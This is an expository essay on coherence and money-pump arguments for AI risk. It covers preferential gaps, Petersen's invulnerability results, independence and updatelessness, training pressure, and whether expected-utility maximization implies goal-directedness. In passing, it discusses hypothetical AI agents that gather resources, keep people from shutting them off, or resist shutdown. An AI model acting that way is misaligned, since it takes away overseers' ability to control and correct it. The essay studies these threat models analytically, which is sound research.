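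By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how to report it. The commenter thought it unreasonable to expect an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. That is fair in general, but completeness is a poor assumption to omit because it is the one a critic is most likely to reject.

### The money pump for completeness

If the theorems assume completeness, it needs a separate argument. The fact that an agent will choose when it must doesn't show that its preferences are complete, because an agent that picks at random may have a preferential gap rather than be indifferent. We can tell the two apart by improving one option slightly, as we did earlier by adding a free dictionary to a reading programme.

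Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when we add a dollar to the egg. If the agent were indifferent between the two, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg, so it has a preferential gap instead.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson discusses a money pump against such gaps that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg and the loss of a dollar. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A and knows it will get two offers.

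1. It can keep A, which ends the dealing, or swap A for B.
2. If it swapped, it can keep B or swap B for A−.

The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept the first swap. It doesn't prefer B to A− either, so it may accept the second. If it accepts both, it ends up with A− although it could have kept A, and it knew this from the start.

This pump is weaker than Maurice's, because his cyclic preferences left him no acceptable way to avoid paying. Here the agent's preferences allow it to make both swaps, but they also allow it to keep A, or to swap once and keep B. Under a policy Thornley proposes, the agent never chooses an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. This policy always avoids the loss, because an agent that has given up A for B will refuse A−, which it ranks below A.

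Thornley proves that the policy will never force the agent to choose a less preferred option if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down A, now faces B and C, and prefers B to C. The policy would force it to act against that preference only by excluding B for ranking below A. By transitivity, C would then rank below A too, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A in the first place. An agent that didn't know which offers were coming might still lose out, but we can blame that on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

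An engineer who wants to build an agent with preferential gaps is a good opponent for the opponent test. To accept the money-pump argument, she would have to grant that her agent will ignore options it has already turned down. She has no reason to grant this. Remembering those options protects the agent without sacrificing anything it wants, which gives her a reason to reject the assumption whatever her view of completeness, so the argument fails the test against her.

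Gustafsson can still reply that a rational agent should consider only the options that remain open and ignore offers it has rejected. But he is asking what rationality requires, and the argument about AI needs a prediction of what agents will do. Even if taking account of rejected offers is irrational, a trained system might do it, just as people honour sunk costs. Thornley notes that people outside AI safety often use money pumps to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, while writers on AI safety use them to argue that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. This second claim needs evidence about how developers will build and train those agents.

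Another commenter on the post found completeness quite reasonable and asked Thornley for a concrete, not obviously foolish example of a powerful and economically useful system that lacks complete preferences. One candidate is a committee whose members each hold a veto. If they disagree about a change, the committee keeps what it has, and a small improvement to the alternative often doesn't change that decision. But committees also make deals, and two of the most serious critics of incomplete preferences base their arguments on this.

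### Contracts between subagents

Alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in the post *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* summarizes this as incomplete preferences that "want to complete". We can picture an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with a complete ranking and a veto, so the agent makes a trade only if no subagent objects.

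In the earlier example of the egg and the album, one subagent ranks B above A and A above A−. The other ranks A above A− and A− above B. They agree only that A is better than A−. Suppose a fair coin decides what the agent will receive. On heads, the agent gets A− and an offer to swap it for B. On tails, it gets B and an offer to swap it for A. After the toss, one of the subagents will veto whichever offer comes up. Before the toss, the agent can choose among four plans.

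| Plan | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A− | B |
| Accept both swaps | B | A |
| Swap only A− for B | B | B |
| Swap only B for A | A− | A |

If the agent refuses both swaps, it has an even chance of A− or B. If it accepts both, it has an even chance of A or B. Both subagents prefer the second lottery, because it replaces A− with A and leaves the chance of B unchanged, so they sign a contract in advance to accept both swaps. With a biased coin, they could keep the chance of B unchanged by agreeing to accept one of the swaps only some of the time. Either way, the agent now trades A− for B and B for A, just as an agent that ranked A above B and B above A− would. An agent without subagents has the same reason to commit itself, since it also prefers A to A−.

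An agent that refuses both swaps does miss an improvement by its own ranking. But the argument assumes a lot. The agent has to know that both offers may come and how likely each is, be able to commit itself in advance, and care only about the overall probabilities of the outcomes. This last condition is close to independence, because we need it to infer from "A is better than A−" that an even chance of A or B is better than an even chance of A− or B.

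How much the contract changes an agent's behaviour also depends on what the agent does when it lacks a preference. Wentworth takes a lack of preference to mean that the agent will not give up either option to get the other. Such an agent refuses both swaps until it signs the contract, so the contract changes its behaviour a great deal. Thornley and his collaborator Sami Petersen take it to mean that either option is acceptable. Their agent can follow any of the four plans in the table except refusing both swaps, so it could just as well settle for B whatever the coin does.

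### Petersen's rule and the view from outside

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) set out to prove that agents with gaps in their preferences need not follow dominated strategies. He distinguishes forcing money pumps, where the agent's preferences require it to take a sure loss, from non-forcing ones, such as Chang's, where they only permit it. He calls an agent invulnerable if it escapes both.

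Petersen starts from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which argues that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency, not completeness or transitivity. Suzumura consistency prohibits any circle of options in which the agent finds each at least as good as the next and strictly prefers one of them to the next. Maurice violates this condition, while the owner of the egg satisfies it. Petersen shows that when there is no uncertainty, a consistent agent that chooses by Bradley's rule of Strong Maximality avoids every forcing pump, even if it never looks ahead. Under this rule, the agent first eliminates every option that it ranks below another, and then every option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one.

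Avoiding non-forcing pumps requires more. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent finds the plans that are still open to it and acceptable now, then picks one that no other such plan dominated earlier. In Chang's pump, the plan of swapping twice leads to A−, and the plan of keeping A dominates it. When the agent later holds B and considers swapping it for A−, its preferences don't settle the choice, but its earlier comparison does, so it keeps B. Petersen proves that the rule makes agents invulnerable whether they re-plan at every step or reason backwards from the end. The proof for agents that re-plan assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards, an assumption he can drop for agents that reason backwards.

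So the charge of dominated strategies is, in a precise sense, false. But the critics have a different complaint, that an agent following such a rule will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts part of this. In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, he writes that agents with gaps in their preferences must stick to plans to avoid losses, and that in each money pump they will then act as if they had completed their preferences. The owner of the egg ends up with A or B and never A−, exactly like an agent that is indifferent between A and B and prefers both to A−.

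In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth argues that the rule only moves the completion to the very beginning. As he understands it, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had whatever complete preferences fit that plan. It may have been permissible for the agent to choose differently, but people who want to control a system care about what it does. This matters to Thornley because he wants to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist shutdown.

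Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we shouldn't infer that it prefers hay, because next time it might walk to the water. He also considers an agent choosing among A, a slightly improved A+, and B. If it has a gap between B and both A options, it may pick B today and A+ tomorrow. Anyone who inferred from the first choice that it prefers B would wrongly predict the second.

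I think Petersen has the stronger argument about prediction, because each choice can fit some completion of the agent's preferences even when no single completion fits them all. Suppose that over many trials of Chang's pump, the agent ends up with A about as often as B. This fits indifference between A and B. Suppose that in another series it chooses among A, A+ and B, and ends up with A+ about as often as B. This fits indifference between A+ and B. But the agent prefers A+ to A, so no complete and transitive ranking fits both series, even though an observer who saw only one of them would find nothing unusual.

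The case is harder when the agent discovers options it had never considered. One of them may be worse than something it has already turned down, and the rule then forces its choice between options it doesn't rank. Petersen calls this loss of freedom trammelling and proves that it has a limit. If the outcomes fall into classes that the agent can rank internally but not against each other, its choice always stays arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For example, an agent that can compare holidays only if they are in the same city will learn to take the best holiday in each city, but it will never have to rank the cities. The proof covers a world without chance events and assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive.

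Wentworth was not fully persuaded. He still asks whether the agent's behaviour will reliably show gaps in a rich environment, whatever preferences its designers feed into the rule. He is reasonably optimistic that it can, but says that choosing a different rule doesn't guarantee it. Other critics reply that for any capable agent with gaps, someone could build an equally capable and often simpler one without them. Even if they are right, this only shows that such an agent is possible, and we would still have to find out which of the two a given training method produces.

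Bales takes a position between the two sides. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model what advanced AI will do rather than how it decides. He mentions this in a footnote and says he can't do justice to the issue there, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. His suspicion is plausible for a single decision problem, where a completed ranking may predict everything the agent does. It is less plausible for a long series of problems, unless something makes the agent settle the same gap in its preferences the same way every time.

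### Continuity and independence

Completeness has attracted the most attention of the axioms, but Bales thinks EXPLOITABILITY fails most plainly for continuity. In the earlier example, A is gaining $10, B is carrying on as you are, and C is dying. Someone violates continuity if she prefers B to taking any chance of death, however small, for $10. Let A− be gaining $10 and then paying a penny. She presumably prefers A− to B. By transitivity, she also prefers A− to any lottery that yields $10 with probability p and death otherwise, even when p is extremely close to 1.

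So if she holds such a lottery, she will pay a penny to get rid of the risk of death, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, 0.01%, or smaller still. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. It isn't a sure loss, even if it seems odd, because each time she pays she gets something she wanted. Nobody has constructed a money pump for continuity that ends in a sure loss.

Bales doubts we can simply predict that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation as well. He imagines a system that promotes well-being and assigns disvalue to suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. If it treats infinitely many people suffering as infinitely bad, it will pay a fixed price to reduce the chance of that by any amount. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit for £100. But the swindler is probably lying, and the system would have to compare the offer with other uses of the £100, so its preference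 might never cost it anything.

The removal test shows how much the conclusion depends on continuity. Mathematicians can still prove representation theorems without it, and Bales cites results that also drop completeness. These theorems describe a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers, so learning that a system belongs to that class tells us less about it. Bales also suggests that modellers might keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, which seems sensible as long as they don't claim to have derived it from money pumps.

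There is a money pump against agents who violate independence, and the Allais lotteries show how it works. Many people prefer L3, which pays $2,500 on tickets 2–34, to L4, which pays $2,400 on tickets 1–34. Both pay nothing on higher numbers. Suppose Claire has this preference, holds L4, and pays a cent to swap it for L3. A host then draws a ticket and at first announces only whether its number is above 34. If it is, she gets nothing and has lost the cent. If it isn't, she has a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Suppose she now prefers $2,400 for certain, so she pays another cent to swap back to L4. Whichever ticket the host drew, she would have done better to keep L4.

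If Claire would instead prefer to keep gambling after the announcement, we can start her with L1. She prefers L2, so she pays a cent for it, and if the number is 34 or lower she pays another cent to return to the gamble that L1 gave her. One of the two pumps therefore works if she has a preference either way after the announcement. If she has a gap between the gamble and the sure $2,400, she has no reason to pay for the second swap, and neither pump works. More broadly, Thornley notes that the money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity in Gustafsson's book all assume completeness. If the case for completeness fails, those arguments lose a premise too.

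Even with complete preferences, Claire can avoid paying. Suppose she holds L3 and knows that, if the number is 34 or lower, the host will offer to swap her gamble for $2,400 at no charge. She foresees that she would accept, which would turn her L3 into L4. An agent who treats her future choices as fixed would pay a cent now to have the offer withdrawn. But Claire could keep L3 for free by deciding now to refuse the offer and then refusing it if it comes, which philosophers call resolute choice.

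When the offer comes, Claire, the resolute agent, prefers the $2,400 but turns it down, so her plan makes her act against a preference she has at the time. Thornley's policy never requires the owner of the egg to do that. Someone who thinks a rational agent always follows its current preferences can therefore object to Claire's plan without objecting to Thornley's policy, which makes the case for independence somewhat stronger than the case for completeness.

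Some people who work on AI reject that view of rationality for their own reasons. Petersen notes that they often discuss resolute choice informally as updatelessness. An updateless agent judges whole policies from its standpoint before it observed anything, and carries out the best one. Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that arguments for expected utility assume an agent stops caring about possibilities once an observation has ruled them out. Bales reports Garrabrant's suggestion that the whole argument fails under a decision theory that drops this assumption. In Claire's case, the assumption is that she stops caring about the tickets above 34 once the host has excluded them. A defender of updatelessness denies this, and the money pump provides no independent reason to accept it. If a highly capable AI could commit itself to policies better than people can, independence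 might be one of the first axioms it could violate without loss.

### Whether training would remove exploitable preferences

Even if someone repaired every money pump argument, we would still need AVOIDANCE, the premise that advanced AI won't be exploitable. The case for it starts from how AI is developed. Researchers work hard to make systems more capable, developers keep the best ones and discard the rest, and AI increasingly helps with the work. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this process should tend to remove them.

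Bales first looks at institutions that have faced similar competitive pressure. Companies compete ruthlessly, yet many are run by boards that decide by majority vote. A three-member board has cyclic preferences if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, even if each member's preferences are transitive. Democracies compete with other states, and their preferences change whenever a new party takes power. These institutions survive, so either being exploitable does them little harm or something else makes up for it. Bales also mentions the finding that humans violate the axioms in ways that many other animals don't. More intelligent agents may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

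He admits that these considerations are only suggestive. One weakness of the comparison with boards is that developers can adjust a model after each mistake in training, whereas nobody adjusts a board's voting procedure every time it loses a dollar. But those adjustments remove only the mistakes the model makes during training, and the VNM axioms cover every possible pair of lotteries, including an enormous number that no system will ever face.

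His more careful argument considers whether immunity to money pumps is worth having. An agent gains nothing from immunity to trades that nobody will offer it. To exploit an AI's cyclic preferences about some rare mineral, a swindler would have to know about the preferences and own some of the mineral. There are also other ways to take an agent's money. Fraudsters lie to their victims, and skilled investors profit from people who understand the market less well. An AI could satisfy all four axioms and still lose money to either, so a developer who wanted to protect it might do better to teach it about finance than to make it satisfy the axioms.

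That effort could have gone into something else, which is already one disadvantage of satisfying the axioms. Another is the computation required. If an agent describes the world in fine detail, maximizing expected utility exactly is intractable. Behaving as if it were maximizing expected utility is also intractable, because the agent would have to solve the same problem in some other way. It can make the problem manageable by using a coarser description or an approximation, but it loses some accuracy.

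A third problem arises if an AI helps to train its own successor. Suppose its preferences are cyclic, so that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to remove one of these. If it gives the successor a preference for A over C, the successor may spend resources to get A where its maker would have wanted C. From the maker's point of view, the repair creates a new way to waste resources. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their vulnerabilities, but this AI has a reason not to make its successor's preferences transitive.

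Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. He doesn't quantify either, and the balance could be different for a system that hostile agents probe constantly. He still accepts a weaker claim, that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet or in which someone is likely to exploit them. Yudkowsky's position was more careful than the simple argument, because he suggested in 2015 that sufficiently optimized agents will *appear* coherent. An AI might be immune to every money pump a human could find and still have preferences that a more capable agent could exploit.

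AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* calls this pressure a coherence force and cautions that, for all we know, it may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. The force also acts only on systems that have preferences of the relevant kind, because a system without preferences has no ranking by which it could end up worse off. The argument therefore fails the bridge test as evidence that advanced AI will maximize expected utility exactly. If it is used only as evidence for a tendency in that direction, it doesn't establish how strong the tendency is. Researchers can investigate the tendency's strength by testing trained systems, and some have begun to check whether language models' choices fit a utility function.

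## From expected utility to goal-directed behaviour

If the money-pump arguments succeed after all and an advanced AI satisfies all four axioms, it will act as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. People who worry about AI usually want to conclude further that the system will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains this as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A very capable goal-directed system could be dangerous, because it would be better than we are at bringing about its favoured outcomes, and those might not be the ones we want. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this conclusion doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function, and plenty of behaviour is harmless.

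### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Let a history h be everything the robot has observed and done so far, and let π(h) be what it does next. Shah's utility function gives one point for each action that matches π(h) and none for any other action. The robot earns a point at every step, so it seems no other behaviour could score higher.

This needs a correction if the robot can affect how long it lasts. Suppose its battery will die after five steps, unless it spends the fifth step plugging itself in, in which case it will run for ten. If it just twitches, it scores 5. If it plugs itself in and then goes back to twitching, it scores 4 + 5 = 9. The real robot just twitches until it stops, so it isn't maximizing this function. One of the researchers who had published the construction before Shah pointed out the problem, and we can fix it by scoring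 each history as a whole:

U = 1 if every action in the history matches π, and U = 0 otherwise.

The robot now gets 1 whatever happens to it, and nothing can get more.

A robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would plug itself in, and might also collect spare batteries and keep people away from the socket. Both robots maximize expected utility, but only this one has a reason to gather resources. Shah similarly argues that a utility function can be slightly wrong without risking the catastrophe people often warn about. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and its designer mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the worst result of the mistake is that he stubs his toe.

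Bales gives the same treatment to an agent that seems to be the victim of a money pump. It starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, pays another to swap the banana for a carrot, and pays a third to get an apple back. Its utility depends on the time. Holding a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 or an apple at time 3 is worth 1, any other holding is worth 0, and each penny costs 0.01. Making all three trades is worth 3 − 0.03 = 2.97. Stopping at the carrot is worth 1.98, keeping the original apple is worth 1, and stopping at the banana is worth 0.99, so the agent does best by paying all three pennies. Grace compares such agents to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

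An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also maximizes expected utility whatever it does. Bales adds that limiting the utility function doesn't rule this out if we can still attribute any beliefs we like to the agent. For example, we could suppose that the twitching robot cares only about money and believes that any other movement would cost it a million pounds.

Once we have settled what the outcomes are, the VNM theorem does limit choices between lotteries, as the Allais example showed. But it doesn't determine what the outcomes are or which of them an agent will prefer. Shah illustrates this with a world without chance events, where the AI can predict everything. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But that world has no lotteries for independence or continuity to constrain, so the axioms require little more than a ranking without cycles.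 We can't infer from such a ranking that a system will take over the world.

### Which outcomes the argument needs

The fruit trader looks foolish only if we assume that an apple counts as the same outcome whenever the agent holds it. Under that assumption, no utility function explains its trades. Suppose each fruit has a fixed value for every period the agent holds it, and refusing an offer ends the dealing. The agent makes the third payment to swap a carrot for an apple, so an apple must be worth more than a carrot. It makes the second payment to get one period with a carrot and one with an apple, instead of two with a banana, so an apple must also be worth more than a banana. The agent should therefore have kept its first apple instead of making the first payment.

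So the argument for danger needs a premise about outcomes. A common choice is that the AI's utility depends on world states, which are snapshots of the world at one time. Yudkowsky's diner fits this description because she cares about the pizza she ends up with. But some ordinary goals don't fit it. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. A single snapshot might not show whether she succeeded, because the records could be lost or forged. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely believing that he played the rest.

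World states are also too detailed to reveal cyclic preferences. Ngo points out that a traveller who goes round in a circle never gets back to exactly the same state, because she is older, remembers the trip, and may be sunburned. If those differences can matter to her, her choices still don't reveal a cycle. To find one, we have to describe states by a few features, such as which city she is in and how much money she has, and assume that she doesn't care about the rest.

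One proposal for choosing the features less arbitrarily, from the discussion of Ngo's work, was to group together all histories that no optimization process in our world is likely to distinguish. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches in one random sequence or another, so a utility function over these groups can't single out the sequence that actually occurred. This makes the claim that an AI maximizes expected utility informative, but it also adds the premise that the AI's preferences will draw the same distinctions as the people and processes that shaped it.

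Defenders of the original argument reply that they had realistic training in mind. If developers grade a system on later results, running in circles will earn low grades, and a preference for circular histories won't survive training. Developers do grade AI systems on results, so this is a good reason to expect some goal-directedness. Shah also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he argues that the reason to expect this comes from facts about what people build, which the theorem doesn't provide. Those facts also need examining, because a system graded on whether it finds the right file might come to care about finding the file, or about following the procedure that usually finds it.

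### Broome on when outcomes differ

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, considers people who follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on your finger. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

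Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable, because anybody can get rid of a cycle as Maurice did, by splitting one option into two. Transitivity then never rules out a choice. Maurice's behaviour can't reveal whether he prefers staying at home having turned down Rome to staying at home having turned down the mountains, because no one can offer him that choice.

Broome considers two ways to give transitivity some content. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, which is close to Gustafsson's rule. Or we could let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent where there is no good reason for a preference. Either way, we have to say that some preferences are irrational on their own, which a Humean can't accept. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation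 of the Outcomes* also criticizes attempts to save the axioms from counterexamples by dividing outcomes more finely.

The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by asking what Maurice cares about. Maurice's preferences are rational if he minds looking like a coward, but irrational if he simply hadn't noticed the cycle. Dreier's approach suits the question about AI better than Broome's rules do. Many people who worry about AI hold that an intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. This is a Humean view of machines, so they can't dismiss a desire to twitch in a particular sequence as one that no rational agent would have. They need evidence about which differences an AI will respond to.

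The conclusion also fails the redescription test. If we describe the fruit trader's outcomes as fruit and money, the trader is throwing money away. If we add the time, it is getting what it wants. If we describe outcomes as whole histories, no behaviour could count as evidence that it isn't getting what it wants. In the dispute over Maher's trees and tables, the two sides disagreed about whether both descriptions fitted the same choice. Here everyone can agree that all three descriptions fit the same trades, and the dispute is about which details matter to the agent.

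### Grace's force towards goals

Grace accepts Shah's construction but thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from it. She objects that his argument is about what coherence logically implies, while we want to know which behaviour is likely. Coherence could make goal-directed behaviour more probable without ruling out other behaviour. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, so an observer may be able to make sense of an agent's behaviour even when the agent is in conflict with itself.

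Her point about probability depends on her point about real preferences. Let C be the claim that an AI is coherent and G the claim that it is goal-directed. Learning C makes G more probable only if Pr(C | G) is greater than Pr(C | not G). If "coherent" means only that some utility function fits the AI's behaviour, then every AI is coherent, so both probabilities are 1 and learning C doesn't change the probability of G.

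Grace illustrates what an agent could lack by describing two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. Likewise, a twitching creature might be doing exactly what it wants, or it might have conflicting urges that it would resolve if it could.

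Grace also imagines an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for a membership that is no better than the first. The assistant might have wanted this exact sequence of deals. But if it wants you to have a good membership and more money, and it weighs those aims differently in each comparison, then both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change it.

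She then argues that such changes will usually make a system more goal-directed. Suppose a creature is undecided about trading blue balls for a red one at any rate between ten and fifteen to one. If it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin or buy balls in some elaborate order. It will also waste less. A company that changes its chief executive every week, with each one reversing the last one's policies, gets less done than one that keeps any of them.

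This is a plausible account of what happens to a system that already has goals of a familiar kind. Grace offers these claims as hypotheses and doesn't know how strong the force is. She notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, the force changes nothing unless the system can detect the conflict, faces a realistic enough chance of loss to make the conflict a priority, wants to fix it, and can alter its own preferences. The system could even conclude instead that losing money must be good, since each trade along the way was good.

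Ngo replies that Grace still hasn't explained what these inner preferences are. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something inside a creature may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objects that this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's construction applies to it too. We could exclude the twitching robot by saying that its exact sequence of twitches isn't an outcome, but coherence doesn't supply that rule about outcomes.

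Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games. Health points are obviously related to health, and someone could prove theorems about them. But trying to maximise an artificial liver's health points would be a bad way to design it, because the concept doesn't describe cells or tissues. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that a theorem showing that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that this could help with priorities, but said he worried about people using utilities to reason about how to design an AI. Both comparisons seem relevant to predicting whether a system will become dangerous. A rough summary of what a system wants could be useful, but we would need to know that it has wants of that kind before relying on theorems about them.

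Shah and Grace disagreed less than their titles suggest. Shah disputed the step from being intelligent to having goals, while Grace defended the step from having weak or conflicting goals to pursuing goals more strongly. Shah accepted that her argument makes sense for that second step, though he didn't know how large the effect is. Grace thought this pressure towards stronger goals probably doesn't act on something with no goals at all. That leaves open how an AI gets its first goals. Shah was inclined to grant that a superintelligent system would care about things, but thought this depends on how people build it, and in 2021 he doubted that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

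### Simplicity, prediction and Bales's third premise

In another reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez agrees that the twitching robot maximizes some utility function, but says that treating it as a maximizer is a terrible way to predict what it will do. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot perfectly. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every movement and picks the one with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, we can often predict a chess program's next move by asking what we would do to win, which is far easier than working through its code by hand. Fernandez therefore suggests that a system is goal-directed when treating it as an expected-utility maximizer is the best way to predict it.

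Shah objected that this may tell us more about the observer than about the system. Many people find it easiest to think of their laptops as having goals, but that is no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez's second version avoids this problem by looking for the shortest program that predicts the system, so that the choice of programming language changes the answer only by a constant. He also points out that a mouse can be goal-directed without being dangerous, since the danger grows with how good a system is at achieving its goals. But Kokotajlo pointed out that to find out whether a new AI fits the definition, we would have to work out its behaviour and compare it with that of many possible maximizers, and by then we could probably say directly whether it would deceive us.

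We can also make claims about utility more informative by asking how a system would behave in other circumstances. Suppose we say the fruit trader wants a banana only at time 1. If it also pays for one at time 2, the utilities we gave it were wrong. New observations can refute a utility function that we fix in advance, but not one that we rewrite after every choice. Shah accepts that expected utility isn't vacuous when we know how a system would act in other situations, but he still concludes that coherence arguments don't show that AI is dangerous unless we also assume something about the world or about which utility functions are possible.

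Bales calls this premise INFORMATIVENESS, the claim that knowing an AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility helps us make useful predictions about it. He rejects it for Shah's reason, then asks which limits on utility functions would make it true. Advanced AI might have fairly simple utility functions, either because these are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. We might also find such limits by studying current systems, if we expect future ones to descend from them.

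Simplicity alone doesn't establish danger. An agent that always takes the option labelled "A" has a very simple policy, and so does a robot that always twitches. Bales suggests in a footnote that goals might also need a broad scope. A utility function that assigns 1 for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many, is simple and hard to satisfy. A system that maximized it might well try to survive and acquire resources.

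Bales recognizes that these limits make coherence a less attractive starting point. Its appeal was that it seemed to offer predictions from almost no assumptions. If we first have to establish that an AI's goals are simple and broad, then most of what we learn about its behaviour comes from that finding. Bales wonders whether the formal model adds much at that point, and recommends using it alongside game theory and less formal ideas about goals. The model may still add something, because if we knew what a system valued, we could use expected utility to work out how it should trade a small chance of a large gain against a sure smaller one.

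### From histories to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of such rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which preferences fit this description, and so shows how much we have to add to the VNM axioms to replace utilities over whole histories with rewards for individual steps.

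They treat a history as a series of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. If an agent's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the VNM axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and we can set the utility of the empty history at 0. If we then define the reward for taking step t after history h as u(h followed by t) − u(h), the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it, so, as with the twitching robot, any behaviour maximises some reward function of this kind.

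To get a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t·A be the lottery that starts with step t and continues as A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires each step t to have a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all A and B

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two histories you get, and one of them will start with an extra step t. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom requires you not to care which history has the extra step, even if you much prefer one history and the step would delay it.

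The reward formula follows quickly. Let B be the empty history and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already shown that an ordinary sum, without discounts or other multipliers, requires a further axiom, additivity.

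The fifth axiom is substantive because it rules out some coherent preferences. Suppose a diner wants soup at lunch or at dinner, but not at both. She prefers salad for dinner if she had soup at lunch, and soup if she had salad. Her preferences are coherent, but they violate the axiom, which requires her to rank the two dinners the same way whatever she had for lunch. Bowling and colleagues give an example involving risk. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1, and strongly dislikes variation in its total. It will choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. This also violates the axiom, because the agent's preferred second choice depends on what happened first.

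Neither the diner nor the cautious agent has any reason to accept the axiom, so an argument that used it to show that all goals are sums of rewards would beg the question against them. Bowling and colleagues instead present the axiom as a condition that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and they note that we can handle the risk example by including more information in each step. If the agent's current observation records what it received earlier, the reward for the current step can take that into account. The diner can likewise treat soup after soup as a different dinner from soup after salad. If every observation contains a complete record of the past, step-by-step rewards can represent any utility function over the histories that can occur. So how restrictive the axiom is depends on how finely we distinguish steps, just as the content of transitivity depended on how finely Maurice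 distinguished his options.

Even with coarse steps, the axiom doesn't make an agent goal-directed. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention that we can express the goal of following a fixed, memoryless policy by giving a reward of +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other. For a robot that always twitches, we can instead give 0 for each twitch and −1 for anything else, with no discounting. Twitching until the battery dies then earns 0 and plugging itself in earns −1, so the robot lets the battery run down. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, a twitch earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The robot then gets 5 if it lets the battery die and 9 if it plugs itself in, so it plugs itself in. Both sets of rewards satisfy all five axioms, and the axioms give us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

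## Theorems about AI systems that resist shutdown

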